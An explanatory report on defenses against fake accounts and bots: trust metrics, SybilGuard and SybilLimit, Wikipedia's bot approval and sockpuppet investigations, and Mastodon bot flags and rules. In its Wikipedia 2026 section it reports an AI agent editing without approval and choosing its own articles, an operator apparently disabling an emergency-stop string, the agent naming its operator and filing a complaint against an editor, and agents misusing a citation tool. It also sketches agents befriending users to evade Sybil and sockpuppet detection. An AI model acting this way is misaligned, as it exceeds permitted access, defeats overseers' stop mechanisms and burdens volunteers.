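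Members of Advogato certified each other as competent developers. A few fixed "seed" accounts, which the site trusted from the start, supplied a limited amount of trust to everyone else. Each account had a capacity that shrank with its distance from the seeds: 800 for a seed, 200 for accounts one or two steps away, 50 for those three steps away, and so on. An account used one unit of trust for its own acceptance and could pass the rest to accounts it had certified. The software calculated how to send as many units as possible through the network and accepted every account that received one.

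Fake accounts can certify each other freely, but trust reaches them only through a real member who has certified one of them. A member with a capacity of 50 can pass on 49 units, so a mistake by that member lets in at most 49 fake accounts, even if the attacker has created a million. If attackers deceive several members, the limit is the sum of what each can pass on.

In *Attack Resistant Trust Metrics*, Levien (2004) reported that the site had more than 1,000 active accounts and very little spam or trolling. He called this evidence anecdotal, and it doesn't show how hard anyone had tried to attack the site.

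The same year, Ruderman (2004), in *A comparison of two trust metrics*, found a flaw in the guarantee. An account's capacity depends on its distance from the seed, and an attacker can shorten that distance. In his example, the attacker deceives one member with a capacity of 400 and 400 members with a capacity of 1, who have nothing to pass on. Together, these members should be able to let in at most 399 fake accounts. But the member with a capacity of 400 has certified one of the attacker's accounts, which now certifies the other 400 members. This moves them closer to the seed and raises their capacity to 25 each, so the deceived members can let in 9,999 fake accounts. In a blog post, *The Advogato trust metric is not attack-resistant*, Ruderman noted that the attacker's gain can grow with the square of the effort.

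Advogato's members were also less careful than the mathematics required. Somebody registered as "rms", the initials programmers use for Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, and 288 members certified the fake account at the highest of the site's three levels. One of them was fairly sure that the account was not Stallman's but certified it anyway because he felt that Stallman deserved the credit.

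Levien disputed that a network needs a central identity service to resist fake accounts, but his method doesn't contradict Douceur's results, because somebody still has to choose the seed. Ruderman explained why any method of this kind needs a trusted starting point. Without one, an attacker could create a fake counterpart for every real member and copy all the certifications between members, leaving the software no way to tell which of the two identical networks is real.

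*SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2006) lets every member serve as their own starting point. It models the network as two groups, honest members and fake accounts. An attacker can create any number of accounts and connect them to each other, but each connection to the honest group, called an attack edge, requires an honest person to trust the attacker. A large group of fake accounts therefore has only a few links to the rest of the network.

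SybilGuard detects this with long routes that pass from friend to friend. Each member sets a random rule in advance, so that routes arriving from the same friend always leave toward the same next person. Ben accepts Alice if a route from her crosses a route from him and the member at the crossing has her key on record. In a network of a million people, the routes are about 2,000 steps long, and those of two honest members almost always cross. Routes from fake accounts must first pass through an attack edge. Routes that come through the same edge then follow the same path and differ only in how many steps they have left. Members along the path record one key for each possible number of steps, so each attack edge admits at most about 2,000 fake accounts.

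At that rate, 500 attack edges would be enough for fake accounts to outnumber a million honest members. *SybilLimit* (Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, 2008) reduced the number of fake accounts to about ten per attack edge by using many short routes, comparing only their last links, and capping how many newcomers any one of those links can admit. An attacker would then need nearly 100,000 attack edges to outnumber the honest members. The number of fake accounts per edge grows with √n log n in SybilGuard and with log n in SybilLimit, where n is the number of honest members. The guarantees apply to nearly all honest members.

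Both proofs assume that the honest part of the network is "fast mixing", meaning that someone who wanders at random from friend to friend could soon be almost anywhere in it. Yu and colleagues checked this on data from Friendster, LiveJournal and a database of computer science papers, and found that 10 to 20 steps were usually enough.

### What later tests found

*An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses* (Viswanath, Post and colleagues, 2010) compared SybilGuard, SybilLimit and two related methods. It found that all four work in much the same way, by ranking accounts by how closely they are connected to the community around a trusted member. This works if honest members form one community, but if they form several with few links between them, an honest member of another community looks much like a fake account.

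To measure the effect, the researchers built a network of 512 honest accounts and attached 256 fake ones with 40 links. They scored each method by how often it ranked a randomly chosen fake account below a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing would score 0.5. They then rearranged the honest accounts' links, keeping the number of links the same, until the accounts formed two separate communities. All the scores fell close to 0.5. Across eight real networks, the methods also did worse where communities were more distinct, with a correlation of −0.81.

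An attacker who chooses his targets does even better. In a Facebook network of graduate students at Rice University, Viswanath and colleagues let the fake accounts place their links near the trusted member. The scores dropped well below 0.5, which means the methods favored fake accounts over honest ones.

These methods probably work poorly on the fediverse, because it consists of separate servers, many of which gather people with a common interest or language. The methods' limits on fake accounts can also be too loose for small communities. In a test with 1,000 original accounts and an average of 789 attack edges, SybilGuard and SybilLimit flagged few of the fake accounts because there were fewer of them than the limits allowed. A limit of ten fake accounts per attack edge helps when the supply is unlimited, but it does little for a server of 300 people worried about forty fake accounts.

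### If software can make friends

None of the proofs establishes how hard it is to obtain an attack edge. SybilGuard's designers considered an attacker who befriends many honest users, and judged this "quite difficult to do on a large scale". By friends they meant people like colleagues or relatives, whom they expected to exchange secret keys outside the network, for instance by phone. Following someone on Mastodon requires much less than that. In 2010, Viswanath and colleagues regarded it as an open question whether links were hard to form on any online social network, and wrote that on some networks they clearly were not.

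Conversational agents further weaken the assumption that attackers will struggle to befriend many honest users. A person who made two new friends a week would need over 900 years to collect the 100,000 attack edges in the SybilLimit example, but a thousand agents would need only a hundred friends each. The agents could keep up these friendships for months, remembering details such as birthdays, before recommending anything.

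The theorem would still hold. If agents obtained 20,000 attack edges in a network of a million honest members, SybilLimit would limit them to about 200,000 accounts. It is unknown whether they could obtain that many. People might trust such accounts enough to answer them but not enough to vouch for them, and these papers contain no experiment that tests this. Douceur's results don't depend on it, because his attacker needs only extra resources or extra time, whether a person or an agent uses them.

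A community could respond by counting only links between people who have met. SybilGuard's notion of friendship and Ford and Strauss's parties both come close to this. This rule would exclude members who live far from everyone else, and someone could still meet other members in person and then let an agent run the account.

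## Wikipedia's bot approvals and sockpuppet investigations, 2002 to 2026

Wikipedia does little to limit how many identities a person can create. Opening an account is free, and people can edit most articles without one. Since 2002, however, anyone who wants to run a bot has needed permission, so Wikipedia keeps an allowlist for bots but not for human editors.

Wikipedia resembles Mastodon and Matrix in how its rules are made, but its hosting is centralized. The Wikimedia Foundation, a nonprofit in California, hosts every language edition. One account works in all of them, and the Foundation's software records all their edits, so the Foundation can see much more activity than any Mastodon administrator can. But volunteers in each edition write their own rules and choose their own administrators, so one edition can allow a bot that another would refuse. Lsjbot, a program by Sverker Johansson,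 had produced 2.7 million short articles by 2014, at up to 10,000 a day, and wrote most of the articles in Cebuano and Waray, two languages of the Philippines. On the English Wikipedia, Johansson would have needed approval before using it to create more than about 25 or 50 articles.

Mistakes are also easier to fix on Wikipedia. It keeps the earlier versions of every page, and any editor can restore one in a few clicks. If a bot on Mastodon sends rude replies to a hundred people, many will read them before a moderator deletes them.

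### How a bot gets approved

Suppose Alice, an experienced editor, wants a bot to remove a deleted category from 4,000 articles. English Wikipedia's bot policy requires her to give the bot its own account, with a name such as AliceBot, and to identify herself as its operator on its user page. She is responsible for everything the bot does and has to repair any damage.

Alice then files a public request describing exactly what the bot will do, how often it will run and how fast, with links to discussions in which other editors agreed that the job was worth doing. Other editors can comment on the request, and the Bot Approvals Group, a panel of technically skilled volunteers whom the community has approved, decides on it. Usually a member of the group first allows a short trial, during which Alice supervises the bot, reviews its edits and corrects its mistakes.

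The trial usually ends after a set number of edits. In *Bot policy/Archive 23* (2008), a record of discussions about the policy, the editor Kaldari described waking up to find that a malfunctioning bot had made nearly 1,000 edits in two hours. Kaldari suggested limiting new bots to five edits a minute. Another editor replied that trials typically stopped at 50 or 100 edits, so speed hardly mattered. The faulty bot averaged about eight edits a minute, so the policy's current limit of 20 a minute for bots without special permission would not have slowed it down. A 50-edit trial would have ended within about six minutes.

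If the trial goes well, the group approves the task and a bureaucrat (an editor who can change other accounts' rights) gives AliceBot the bot flag. Unlike the owner of a Mastodon bot, Alice cannot set this flag herself. The software relaxes some technical limits for flagged accounts and hides their edits by default from the list of recent changes, where volunteers look for vandalism. An approved bot therefore gets less scrutiny than a new human editor, which makes the trial more important.

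The approval covers only the task in the request, so Alice would usually have to apply again for a completely new one. The policy quotes an editor called Headbomb, who compares approval to a driving license, which a driver can lose and which does not permit speeding. The approval lapses if both Alice and the bot are inactive for two years.

A bot's operator can have it check a certain page before each edit, so that any editor can stop it in an emergency by changing that page. The policy recommends this for some bots but does not require it. An administrator can also stop a bot by blocking its account. Administrators can block an unapproved bot as soon as they find it, even if its edits are good.

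Alice's approval applies only to the English edition, so to run the same bot on the French Wikipedia, she would have to follow the rules there. A few bots avoid this because stewards, volunteers with authority across all of Wikimedia's sites, have approved them globally. Each edition can still decide whether to accept global bots. The English Wikipedia accepts them "subject to local requirements", and its policy mentions bots that link articles on the same subject in different languages. That job suited global approval because it was the same in every edition, but most of it disappeared in 2013, when Wikimedia moved these links to a central database.

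Roughly 300 accounts held the bot flag on the English Wikipedia in the mid-2020s. A single bot making 20 edits a minute can make 28,800 in a day. By one estimate from around 2015, bots were removing half of all vandalism.

### Finding undeclared accounts

The approval system only covers operators who apply. Those who don't can open ordinary accounts, and somebody has to notice that an account is automated or that its owner already has several others.

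An editor who suspects that one person runs several accounts can open a sockpuppet investigation, a public page that sets out the evidence. Most of this evidence is behavioral. Two accounts may defend the same sentence in an obscure article, describe their edits in the same odd phrases, or never be active at the same time. Administrators often block accounts on behavior alone. An easy case is an account that resumes a blocked account's argument an hour after the block.

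In harder cases they can ask someone with access to CheckUser for help. This tool shows the IP addresses and browser details an account has recently used, and which other accounts have used the same addresses. Only a few dozen volunteers on the English Wikipedia have access. These volunteers sign a confidentiality agreement and need a specific reason for each check, and the software logs every search so that others can review it. The volunteers normally announce whether the accounts appear related without publishing the addresses.

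These limits protect people who edit about their government or their illness, but they also make some sockpuppets harder to detect. Wikimedia deletes the data after about three months, so CheckUser cannot compare a new account with one that stopped editing last year. IP addresses are also imperfect evidence of identity, because thousands of students at a university may share one and a single person may use several by editing from home, a phone and a café.

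On August 31, 2015, the Wikimedia Foundation announced that volunteers on the English Wikipedia had used these methods to identify and block 381 accounts in a case they called Orangemoody, after the first account they had identified. The accounts' operators looked for draft articles that Wikipedia's reviewers had rejected, many of them about small businesses and artists. They then contacted the subjects, posing as established editors, and offered to publish the articles for money. Some victims later received demands for more money to protect their articles from deletion.

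Editors deleted 210 articles the accounts had created, or about one for every two accounts. Most accounts had therefore done little that would look suspicious on its own, and editors had to find the connections between them. The accounts they found had been active between late April and early August, roughly the period for which CheckUser still had data, but the investigators suspected that the scheme had started earlier.

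### What sockpuppets have in common

Because of these privacy limits, outside researchers cannot look up which Wikipedia accounts share an IP address. *An Army of Me* (Kumar, Leskovec and colleagues, 2017) instead applied the administrators' approach to other communities. Disqus, a company that runs comment sections for other websites, gave the researchers records from nine communities, including CNN, Breitbart, NPR and Major League Baseball. The data covered 2.9 million users and 62.7 million posts, each with an anonymized IP address.

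The researchers first removed the busiest 5% of IP addresses in each community, since many unrelated people might share them, and the 5% of accounts that had used the most addresses. They then looked for accounts that, in at least three discussions, had posted from the same address within 15 minutes of each other. This gave them 3,656 sockpuppets in 1,623 groups, most of which were pairs. They counted every account in a group as a sockpuppet, whether or not its owner was hiding anything.

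Many owners apparently were not hiding anything, since the accounts in 403 groups had nearly identical display names. In 947 groups the names were clearly different, and these accounts were more likely to appear in the same discussions. Moderators deleted 11% of their posts, compared with 8% for accounts with similar names. Only 30% of sockpuppets backed up their partners in arguments, and 10% argued against them. The researchers suspected that some of these opponents made weak arguments on purpose to discredit the other side.

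Kumar and colleagues then compared the sockpuppets with ordinary users who had written similar numbers of posts in the same discussions. The two groups wrote slightly differently, but a moderator could not detect the differences by reading a few comments. Sockpuppets averaged 12.4 words per sentence and ordinary users 12.9, and the word "I" made up 7.6% of sockpuppets' words compared with 7.4% of ordinary users'. The groups differed much more in how pairs of accounts interacted. Two sockpuppets with the same owner voted on each other's posts 9.35 times on average, compared with 0.40 times for a random pair of ordinary users.

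A classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories, showed the same contrast. When it judged accounts individually, it rated a random sockpuppet as more suspicious than a random ordinary user 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When it was given a known sockpuppet and two candidates, it picked that account's partner 91% of the time.

The second result is probably too optimistic for real investigations. The researchers found the pairs by looking for accounts that posted in the same discussions at the same time, and the classifier used how often two accounts commented together as one of its inputs. The study also missed anyone who used a separate address for each account, so it does not show how well the method would find more careful owners.

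Sockpuppets were also rare in the data, at about one in 800 accounts. Even a much better classifier, one that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged only 10% of ordinary users, would flag about 88 ordinary users for every sockpuppet it caught if applied to all 2.9 million accounts. Wikipedia's investigators avoid much of this problem by starting with a suspicious account and looking for others connected to it, which is the task the actual classifier did best.

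Someone running AI agents could weaken the connections between accounts that investigators look for. A person writing for five accounts may get tired and repeat himself, while five agents can write at different hours, take up different subjects and never vote for each other. The product they promote would still connect them, as it connected reworded advertisements on Usenet.

### AI agents on Wikipedia in 2026

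In the first week of March 2026, a new account called TomWikiAssist began editing the English Wikipedia, mostly on AI safety and long-term forecasting. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes a blog post in which the agent listed three articles it had written, "Long Bets", "Constitutional AI" and "Scalable Oversight". The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes "Long Bets" as a competent summary that might have passed a casual review.

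The volunteers who check every new article recognized its style as AI-generated and flagged it on March 6. According to ForkLog, an editor called SecretSpectre contacted the account, which immediately replied that it was an AI agent. It ran on Claude, Anthropic's language model, through OpenClaw, a program that lets a model act on its own. Ilyas Lebleu, a volunteer who had founded a project to clean up AI-generated text, then blocked the account as an unapproved bot. The agent had also broken a guideline against using language models to write new articles from scratch.

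The agent accepted part of this in a later blog post, which Gizmodo quoted: "I hadn't filed for approval, I was editing at scale, I got blocked. Fair". According to the post, the agent's operator told it to edit Wikipedia, but it chose the articles and made the changes without human approval.

Editors also tried to stop the agent with a string of characters designed to trigger safety features in Claude. The first time, the agent stopped responding. About a week later, Lebleu asked the agent on its discussion page what its purpose had been, and it answered at length and gave what it said was its operator's full name. Another editor posted the string again, but it had no effect. The Wikipedian reports that an editor found evidence in the agent's public code that the operator had changed the code between the two attempts, which suggests that an operator can disable this kind of emergency stop.

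The agent then posted a complaint of harassment and incivility against the editor who had used the string, and asked uninvolved editors to file it formally. In response, administrators removed its access to its own discussion page. By then the volunteers had spent far more time on the argument than on correcting the articles.

Wikipedia's bot policy defines a bot mainly as software that makes changes without further human decisions. That describes TomWikiAssist well, and administrators needed no new rule to block it. Some editors thought the case exposed a gap in the rules, because much of the policy concerns speed and the agent had worked at a human pace. This seems only partly right given that definition, though the agent's pace did remove one of the signs by which editors usually notice a bot.

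Lebleu told reporters that editors had been lucky this agent operated openly. On March 19, administrators received a report about another suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had ignored warnings while making AI-generated edits to a range of articles. It connected through residential proxies, which route traffic through strangers' home connections, making an IP address much less useful as evidence. The account became inactive without explanation, and administrators blocked it.

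The next day, after months of debate, editors accepted a stricter rule on language models, as 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* reported. The old guideline prohibited only using AI to write new articles from scratch. The new one also prohibits using language models to generate or rewrite text in existing articles. It makes exceptions for translation and for basic corrections to an editor's own writing, according to Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026). Lebleu, who proposed the new rule, told Adair (2026) in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day" and cause more disruption than a person using the same technology.

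Because the rule is about text rather than accounts, editors do not have to work out whether they are dealing with an agent or with a student pasting from ChatGPT. They still have to recognize AI-generated text, and they can make mistakes. Gilbert (2026), in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now*, reports that her moderation team at AskHistorians, a Reddit forum, has sometimes banned real people because it took them for bots.

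In September 2026, the English Wikipedia began automatically warning people who paste in text with hidden traces of a chatbot, and the other editions followed in October. The warning appears in the visual editor, so it may remind a careless student of the rule, but an agent that submits its edits another way will not see it.

Volunteers do not notice every unapproved agent. On October 5, 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation announced that it had found unapproved edits by agents it believed OpenAI had operated. The Foundation said that none of these edits were on pages general readers would see (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis*, 2026). Some had a purpose unrelated to the encyclopedia. The agents had tried to misuse a citation tool to fetch data from other websites (Greig, *Wikimedia Foundation*, 2026). Agents had also made millions of automated requests, which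 may have contributed to a partial outage of one Wikimedia service in May.

The Foundation began its investigation only after reports of similar behavior on other websites. It found no evidence that the agents had stolen information or used its sites to coordinate, but was concerned about how much work the investigation took. It asked AI companies to make their agents easy for website owners to identify.

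### Why approval suits some bots better than others

Approval works well for AliceBot because its task is narrow. Reviewers who have seen it remove a category from 50 articles have a good idea of what it will do to the next 3,950. The policy is strict about tasks that need more judgment, and normally prohibits unsupervised bots from correcting spelling because an apparent mistake may be part of a quotation or a name.

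Bots that use machine learning can be approved. ClueBot NG has used a neural network to find and undo vandalism since 2010. It sometimes undoes a good edit, but the policy allows such bots if the community has accepted their rate of false alarms. Editors can estimate that rate because the bot makes the same kind of decision each time. A trial of TomWikiAssist would have been less informative, because 50 good edits to articles about forecasting would not show how it would handle a living person's biography or an argument with another editor.

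The ability to revert edits also helps with agents, as long as they only edit articles. Editors could remove TomWikiAssist's text as easily as anyone else's, but they could not recover the hours they spent on its complaint. Reverting an edit also does not undo a request that a citation tool has already sent to another website.

The policy relies most heavily on the operator. Operators must answer questions about their bots promptly and politely, and they are not supposed to use the bot's account to do it. They also have a reputation among other editors that they would not want to lose. The agent TomWikiAssist, however, answered questions itself, and its user page said "I take responsibility for verifying the accuracy" of its contributions. That promise gave editors little assurance, because its operator could open another account. The agent also named its operator, but this did not establish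 who was responsible, because it could have made the name up and Wikipedia has strict rules against revealing editors' identities.

An agent with one well-defined job and an operator like Alice could probably go through the existing approval process. The policy also covers bots that take instructions from other editors, if the bot verifies who gave each instruction and names that person publicly. But a request for approval must state precisely what the bot will do, and TomWikiAssist's operator had let it choose its own articles.

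## Bot flags and bot rules on federated servers, 2016 to 2024

Mastodon, released in 2016, has no counterpart to Wikipedia's Bot Approvals Group. Someone who wants a bot that posts train delays opens an ordinary account for it, then ticks a box in its profile to declare it automated. Nobody reviews the program unless the server has its own rule about bots. A server's best chance to stop an unwanted bot is therefore when someone requests the account.

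### Getting an account

A Mastodon administrator can let anyone sign up, require a moderator to approve each new account, or close public sign-ups. Fedi.Tips' *Controlling sign-ups on your Mastodon server* explains that invitations are separate from these settings. An invitation is a link to the sign-up form that works even when public sign-ups are closed, and it can expire after a set time or number of uses.

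Open registration takes the least work. The applicant chooses a username and password and clicks a link in a confirmation email, and the moderators do nothing until someone complains. Clicking the link proves only that the applicant can read mail at that address. According to mastodon.bot's *Frequently Asked Questions*, written for people who run bots on that server, each bot needs its own email address, but most providers let one mailbox receive mail at several addresses. Lemmy's *Introduction* says that an email address is optional unless the administrator requires one.

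A CAPTCHA adds a puzzle to registration that is meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. On Lemmy, applicants type the letters and numbers they see in a picture or hear in a recording. Since version 4.2, Mastodon has supported hCaptcha, an outside company's CAPTCHA, which newcomers solve when they confirm their email address. A CAPTCHA takes no moderator time once it is running. However, Mastodon warns that it can make registration much less accessible, particularly for people who are blind or have low vision, and that some may have privacy concerns about a central CAPTCHA service.

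A written application takes more work for both the applicant and the moderator. The applicant explains in a few sentences why they want to join, or answers a question set by the administrator, and then waits for a moderator to read it. Kissane and Kazemi, who interviewed the teams running eleven servers for Fediverse Governance (2024), found that these reviews varied widely. One cooperative asked applicants how they would like to take part in the server, and an on-call moderator read the answers every day or two. At a server for scholars, a moderator said anyone who didn't look like a bot would probably get in.

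The application that took the least work to review was on botsin.space, a Mastodon server for bots that ran from 2017 to 2024. The server's description asked applicants to include a "magic word", "spreadsheet", to show that they had read the page, and a moderator could check for it at a glance. In muffinlabs' *botsin.space postmortem* (2024), the server's founder recalled that new accounts were never much trouble, especially after he added the magic word and stopped accepting unverified sign-ups. The word kept out scripts that filled in every form the same way, but a program that could read the description and follow its instructions would have passed.

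Invitations shift the work of screening newcomers to existing members. Wandering Shop, another server in Kissane and Kazemi's interviews, first tried approving applications, but it received many spam registrations, and one or two administrators had to look up each applicant. It then switched to an invitation code that changed every week and admitted up to 100 people. Members could give the code to friends but were asked not to post it publicly, because an author had once put an open invitation on her web page and flooded the server with newcomers. Like Advogato's certificates, the codes are reliable only if members are careful about whom they give them to. Since everyone shares one code, the server has no record of which member invited a newcomer.

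None of the six teams that Kissane and Kazemi studied most closely allowed open registration, and many of the people they interviewed said that restricting sign-ups kept the work manageable. An administrator of Piaille, a French-language server with open registration, described "bot waves" as tiring. But the three servers with open registration were also the largest, with about 4,000 to 11,000 active users a month, so they would probably have had more trouble even if they had restricted sign-ups.

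A gate also protects only the server that has it. Elm.example may review every application and still receive spam from accounts that oak.example let in without review. In February 2024, spammers used scripts to create accounts with random names on open-registration servers running Mastodon or Misskey, another fediverse server program. Many of these servers were small and their administrators were not watching them, according to the Mastodon server Sunny Garden (2024).

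Mastodon responded with version 4.2.8, described in its *Releases*. The update closed registration by default on new servers and on existing ones whose administrators had never chosen a setting. It also made open servers require approval for new accounts if no moderator had been active for a week. Any activity counts, even a moderator's ordinary use of an app, so the rule covers abandoned servers but not those whose active moderators ignore sign-ups. Sunny Garden expected the update to have little immediate effect on the spam, but thought it would encourage better habits.

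### How a profile declares a bot

When Alice ticks "This is an automated account", her server updates the profile it sends to other servers. A shortened version might look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "Service",
  "preferredUsername": "delays",
  "name": "Oak Line delays",
  "summary": "Posts delays on the Oak Line.",
  "attachment": [
    {
      "type": "PropertyValue",
      "name": "Operator",
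      "value": "@alice@oak.example"
    }
  ]
}
```

Mastodon has a bot flag, a box that owners tick to mark an account as a bot. Ticking it changes the account's type from Person to Service. These types come from ActivityStreams, the standard vocabulary that ActivityPub uses to describe accounts. ActivityStreams calls anything that can act on the network an actor, and its actor types include Person for a human being, Application for a piece of software and Service for a service of any kind.

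When elm.example receives the profile, it treats either Service or Application as a bot flag and shows Ben the word "Automated" beside the account's name. Mastodon added this in version 2.4.0, in 2018. The last part of the fragment is an ordinary profile field where Alice names herself as the operator. She could have left it out or written someone else's name.

According to Mastodon, the badge indicates that an account "may perform automated actions, may not be monitored, or identifies as a robot". Replies to an unmonitored account may go unread. The flag does not protect an account from suspension, although at least one developer believed it would. In *Accounts are getting suspended*, a discussion on the programming site GitHub, the developer complained that Mastodon accounts used for automated tests had been suspended even though they carried the flag.

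Developers can also give a bot the wrong type. In *So you want to make a fediverse bot?*, Rundle (2023) told people writing their own software that Mastodon recognizes the type "bot". Mastodon's documentation lists only Application and Service, so a developer who used "bot" in good faith would not get the badge.

Lemmy and Misskey also use the Service type, so a bot declared on one of these programs can appear as a bot on the others. Lemmy users can hide posts from every declared bot, including useful ones, by turning off "Show Bot Accounts". Mastodon shows the badge, but readers have to mute or block bots one by one. In Misskey, developers of other bots can also use the flag to keep their programs out of endless exchanges with the account.

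Nostr profiles have an optional "bot" field for accounts whose content is wholly or partly automated. The owner signs the profile with a private key, so no administrator can correct the field. Each app's developers decide whether to display it.

Matrix has no comparable flag that travels with a profile. Its closest equivalent is the application service, a program that a home server's administrator registers in a configuration file. The file reserves a range of account names for the program, which can then create and control accounts under those names. A bridge between Matrix and another chat network, for example, can use this to give each person on the other network a Matrix account. The registration stays on the home server, and a bot can also run from an ordinary account without being registered. Matrix also has a message type called a notice, intended for automated messages. Bots are not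 supposed to reply to notices automatically, which helps prevent endless exchanges between programs, as Misskey's flag does.

| | Who sets it | Who can see it | Who can correct it | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastodon bot flag | The account's owner | Anyone, if their server's software reads the actor type | The owner, or whoever runs the home server | An "Automated" badge |
| Lemmy bot setting | The account's owner | Anyone, if their server's software reads the actor type | The owner, or whoever runs the home server | Lemmy users can hide posts from all declared bots |
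| Misskey bot flag | The account's owner | Anyone, if their server's software reads the actor type | The owner, or whoever runs the home server | A bot mark, and a warning to developers of other bots |
| Nostr "bot" field | The holder of the private key | Anyone whose app displays it | Only the holder of the private key | Whatever each app chooses |
| Matrix application service | The home server's administrator | People who run the home server | The home server's administrator | The program controls a reserved range of accounts |

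### What another server can check

Servers sign the messages they exchange, so elm.example can verify that the profile of Alice's bot came from oak.example, but it cannot verify that the type is true. Oak.example passes on whatever type Alice chose, and nothing in the profile lets elm.example check it. If the administrator of oak.example runs a hundred bots and describes them all as Person, every other server will receive a hundred apparently human profiles with valid signatures.

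A link to a website is easier to check, because the receiving server can fetch the page and confirm the link itself. If Alice puts her own site in the bot's profile and the site links back to the profile, Mastodon marks the link as verified. That is evidence of who controls the account, but it doesn't show whether a program writes the posts.

The bot flag is still useful when present, since spammers have little reason to announce that their accounts are automated. Fedi.Tips' *Why are some accounts marked "Automated" on Mastodon?* calls the label a sign of a good bot and notes that bad ones usually try to pass as people. A missing flag provides almost no information, because the account could belong to a person, a spammer or a student who runs a bot and forgot to tick the box.

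If Ben notices that the student has forgotten, he can report the account, but only someone on its home server, not his own moderators, can correct the profile at its source. *Allow admins to flag bot accounts*, a proposal discussed by the developers of Pleroma, another program for fediverse servers, would have made this easier. Administrators could already change a user's actor type through a technical interface, and the proposal would have given them a menu for choosing between Person and Service. This would help when members are careless, but only if the administrator is honest.

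Even an honest owner may be unsure whether to tick the bot box, because many accounts are only partly automated. Alice might write a week's posts on Sunday and have a program publish them, or let a program copy her blog posts to Mastodon. Hachyderm's *Bot and Post Automation*, the policy of a technology-oriented server with more than 10,000 members, says that the line is thin and draws it mostly by whether a person composed the post and whether the post is meant to repeat. tucson.social's *Automation Guidelines*, for a community in Arizona that runs on Lemmy, suggests that people who use some automation write "cyborg account" in their profiles.

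Members of social.coop, a cooperatively run Mastodon server, discussed the same difficulty in June 2025. One wanted to avoid accounts that only reposted material from elsewhere, but would have preferred a way to filter out all bots over a ban. Another, Justin du Coeur, followed many such accounts and considered them a service. He argued for rules against bad behavior, such as impersonation or overwhelming numbers of posts, because it is hard to tell bots from people. Ammar, who had started the discussion (*Policy on bot accounts*, 2025), agreed but still suggested that people declare automated accounts when they sign up. The two proposals fit together well, since declarations help readers avoid declared bots and rules about behavior also cover undeclared ones.

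### Rules for bots that follow them

Hachyderm requires bots to use the bot flag and their owners to verify them with the server, which means agreeing to its rules for specialized accounts. This is much less demanding than Wikipedia's approval process. Almost all of Hachyderm's bots must also put the hashtag #hachybots in every post, which lets Mastodon users hide these bots all at once by filtering out the hashtag.

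Many of the other rules deal with consent. On Hachyderm, a bot may reply to someone who tags it, but it may not search for a keyword and reply to everyone who uses that word. It may not answer every later message in a conversation just because people's apps tag it automatically. Bots that collect or use people's data, even public data, need permission first.

Rundle extends the idea of consent to bots following people and liking or sharing their posts. A person can consent by following the bot, for example, or by sending it an agreed word. Botsin.space had a simpler rule that a bot could mention someone only if that person followed it or had started the conversation.

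Consent rules have an advantage over the bot flag, because other people can see when an account breaks them. If the train bot sends Ben an advertisement, he knows whether he ever followed or tagged it. He doesn't need to find out whether a program wrote the message, and the same advertisement would be just as unwelcome from a person.

Posting limits are also easy to check. They mainly protect small servers, where one busy bot can fill the shared timeline. Hachyderm allows five automated or scheduled posts a day, with exceptions on request. Rundle recommends three, unless the bot has a specific reason to post more often, as a bot imitating Big Ben does. Rundle also advises making posts "unlisted", so anyone can read them but they stay out of the public timelines.

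On tucson.social, at least 75% of the last 20 posts in a community should come from people, so all its bots combined should account for no more than five. A bot's owner should normally ask a community's moderators before using the bot there, and bots may not vote on other people's posts or comments.

Botsin.space enforced its limit on public posts with software. After an account made a public post, the server made all of that account's posts in the next six hours unlisted, so a bot could reach the public timelines only about four times a day. This applied to every account, whether or not it carried the bot flag.

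However, an operator can get around a per-account limit by running more accounts. Forty accounts can each make five posts a day, or 200 in total, without breaking the rule. Tucson.social's limit is harder to evade this way because it counts all the bots in a community together, but someone first has to recognize the accounts as bots. These rules were written for people whose bots posted too much or replied too readily, and who would fix them once a moderator explained the problem.

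Several servers also ask bot owners to identify themselves. Tucson.social requires the owner's name and a way to reach them in the bot's profile. Rundle recommends the same, along with a plan for shutting the bot down, since people might rely on a bot for storm warnings and not notice when it stops. Botsin.space encouraged owners to identify themselves but let them stay anonymous. If someone asked who ran a bot, the founder forwarded the message to the owner and almost never gave out contact details. This let people reach an owner without learning who it was, but they had to trust the founder to pass the message on.

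### botsin.space

Colin, a web developer, opened botsin.space in April 2017. He had found it awkward to create a bot on Mastodon, so he changed the software to make it easier and invited other people to use his server. Artists, students and professors joined, along with people who wanted to bring news feeds to the fediverse. formerlytomato's *Fediverse Spotlight #6* lists bots that made haikus from Wikipedia articles and posted programmers' notes out of context. Colin's own bots included one that drew a river in emoji.

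People could open as many accounts as they liked, provided they did not set up a "bot farm". The rules banned bots that harassed people, promoted cryptocurrency or existed only to track other users. They also banned bots that used ChatGPT or other big companies' language models, although owners could run their own model or ask for an exception.

Accounts on botsin.space posted far more than people do. *RIP botsin.space* (muffinlabs, 2024) puts the server's total at about 32 million posts, compared with about 110 million from the more than 2 million users of mastodon.social, one of the largest Mastodon servers. The server directory mastodon.help listed 8,978 accounts on botsin.space in April 2025. The average was therefore roughly 3,600 posts per account, compared with about 55 on mastodon.social.

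Colin handled moderation alone for at least part of this time, and in most months he received few reports or none. Many reports had no description of the problem and no link to a post, so he had to investigate, and he usually found nothing wrong. He thought someone could easily use the report button to wear out a server's volunteers. The low number of complaints is encouraging, but the server's users had chosen to declare their bots and keep them in a place meant for bots.

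For other servers, the main benefit of botsin.space was that they could make one decision about thousands of bots. Formerlytomato points out that an administrator could federate with botsin.space or block it. The administrator could also limit it, so that members saw only the bots they followed.

Of the 74 servers that mastodon.help listed as restricting botsin.space, 53 had limited it and 21 had suspended it. Seven of the 21 used the domain channel.org or one of its subdomains, so the list probably reflects fewer than 74 separate decisions. The directory includes only confirmed restrictions, so the true number of servers may have been higher. Still, very few of the about 48,000 servers that botsin.space had encountered appear on the list.

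A server for bots lets anyone block its accounts with a single setting, but it hosts only bots whose operators choose to put them there. Spammers would gain nothing by doing so. Blocking botsin.space therefore hid many harmless bots from people who disliked them, but the accounts that most worried administrators were on other servers.

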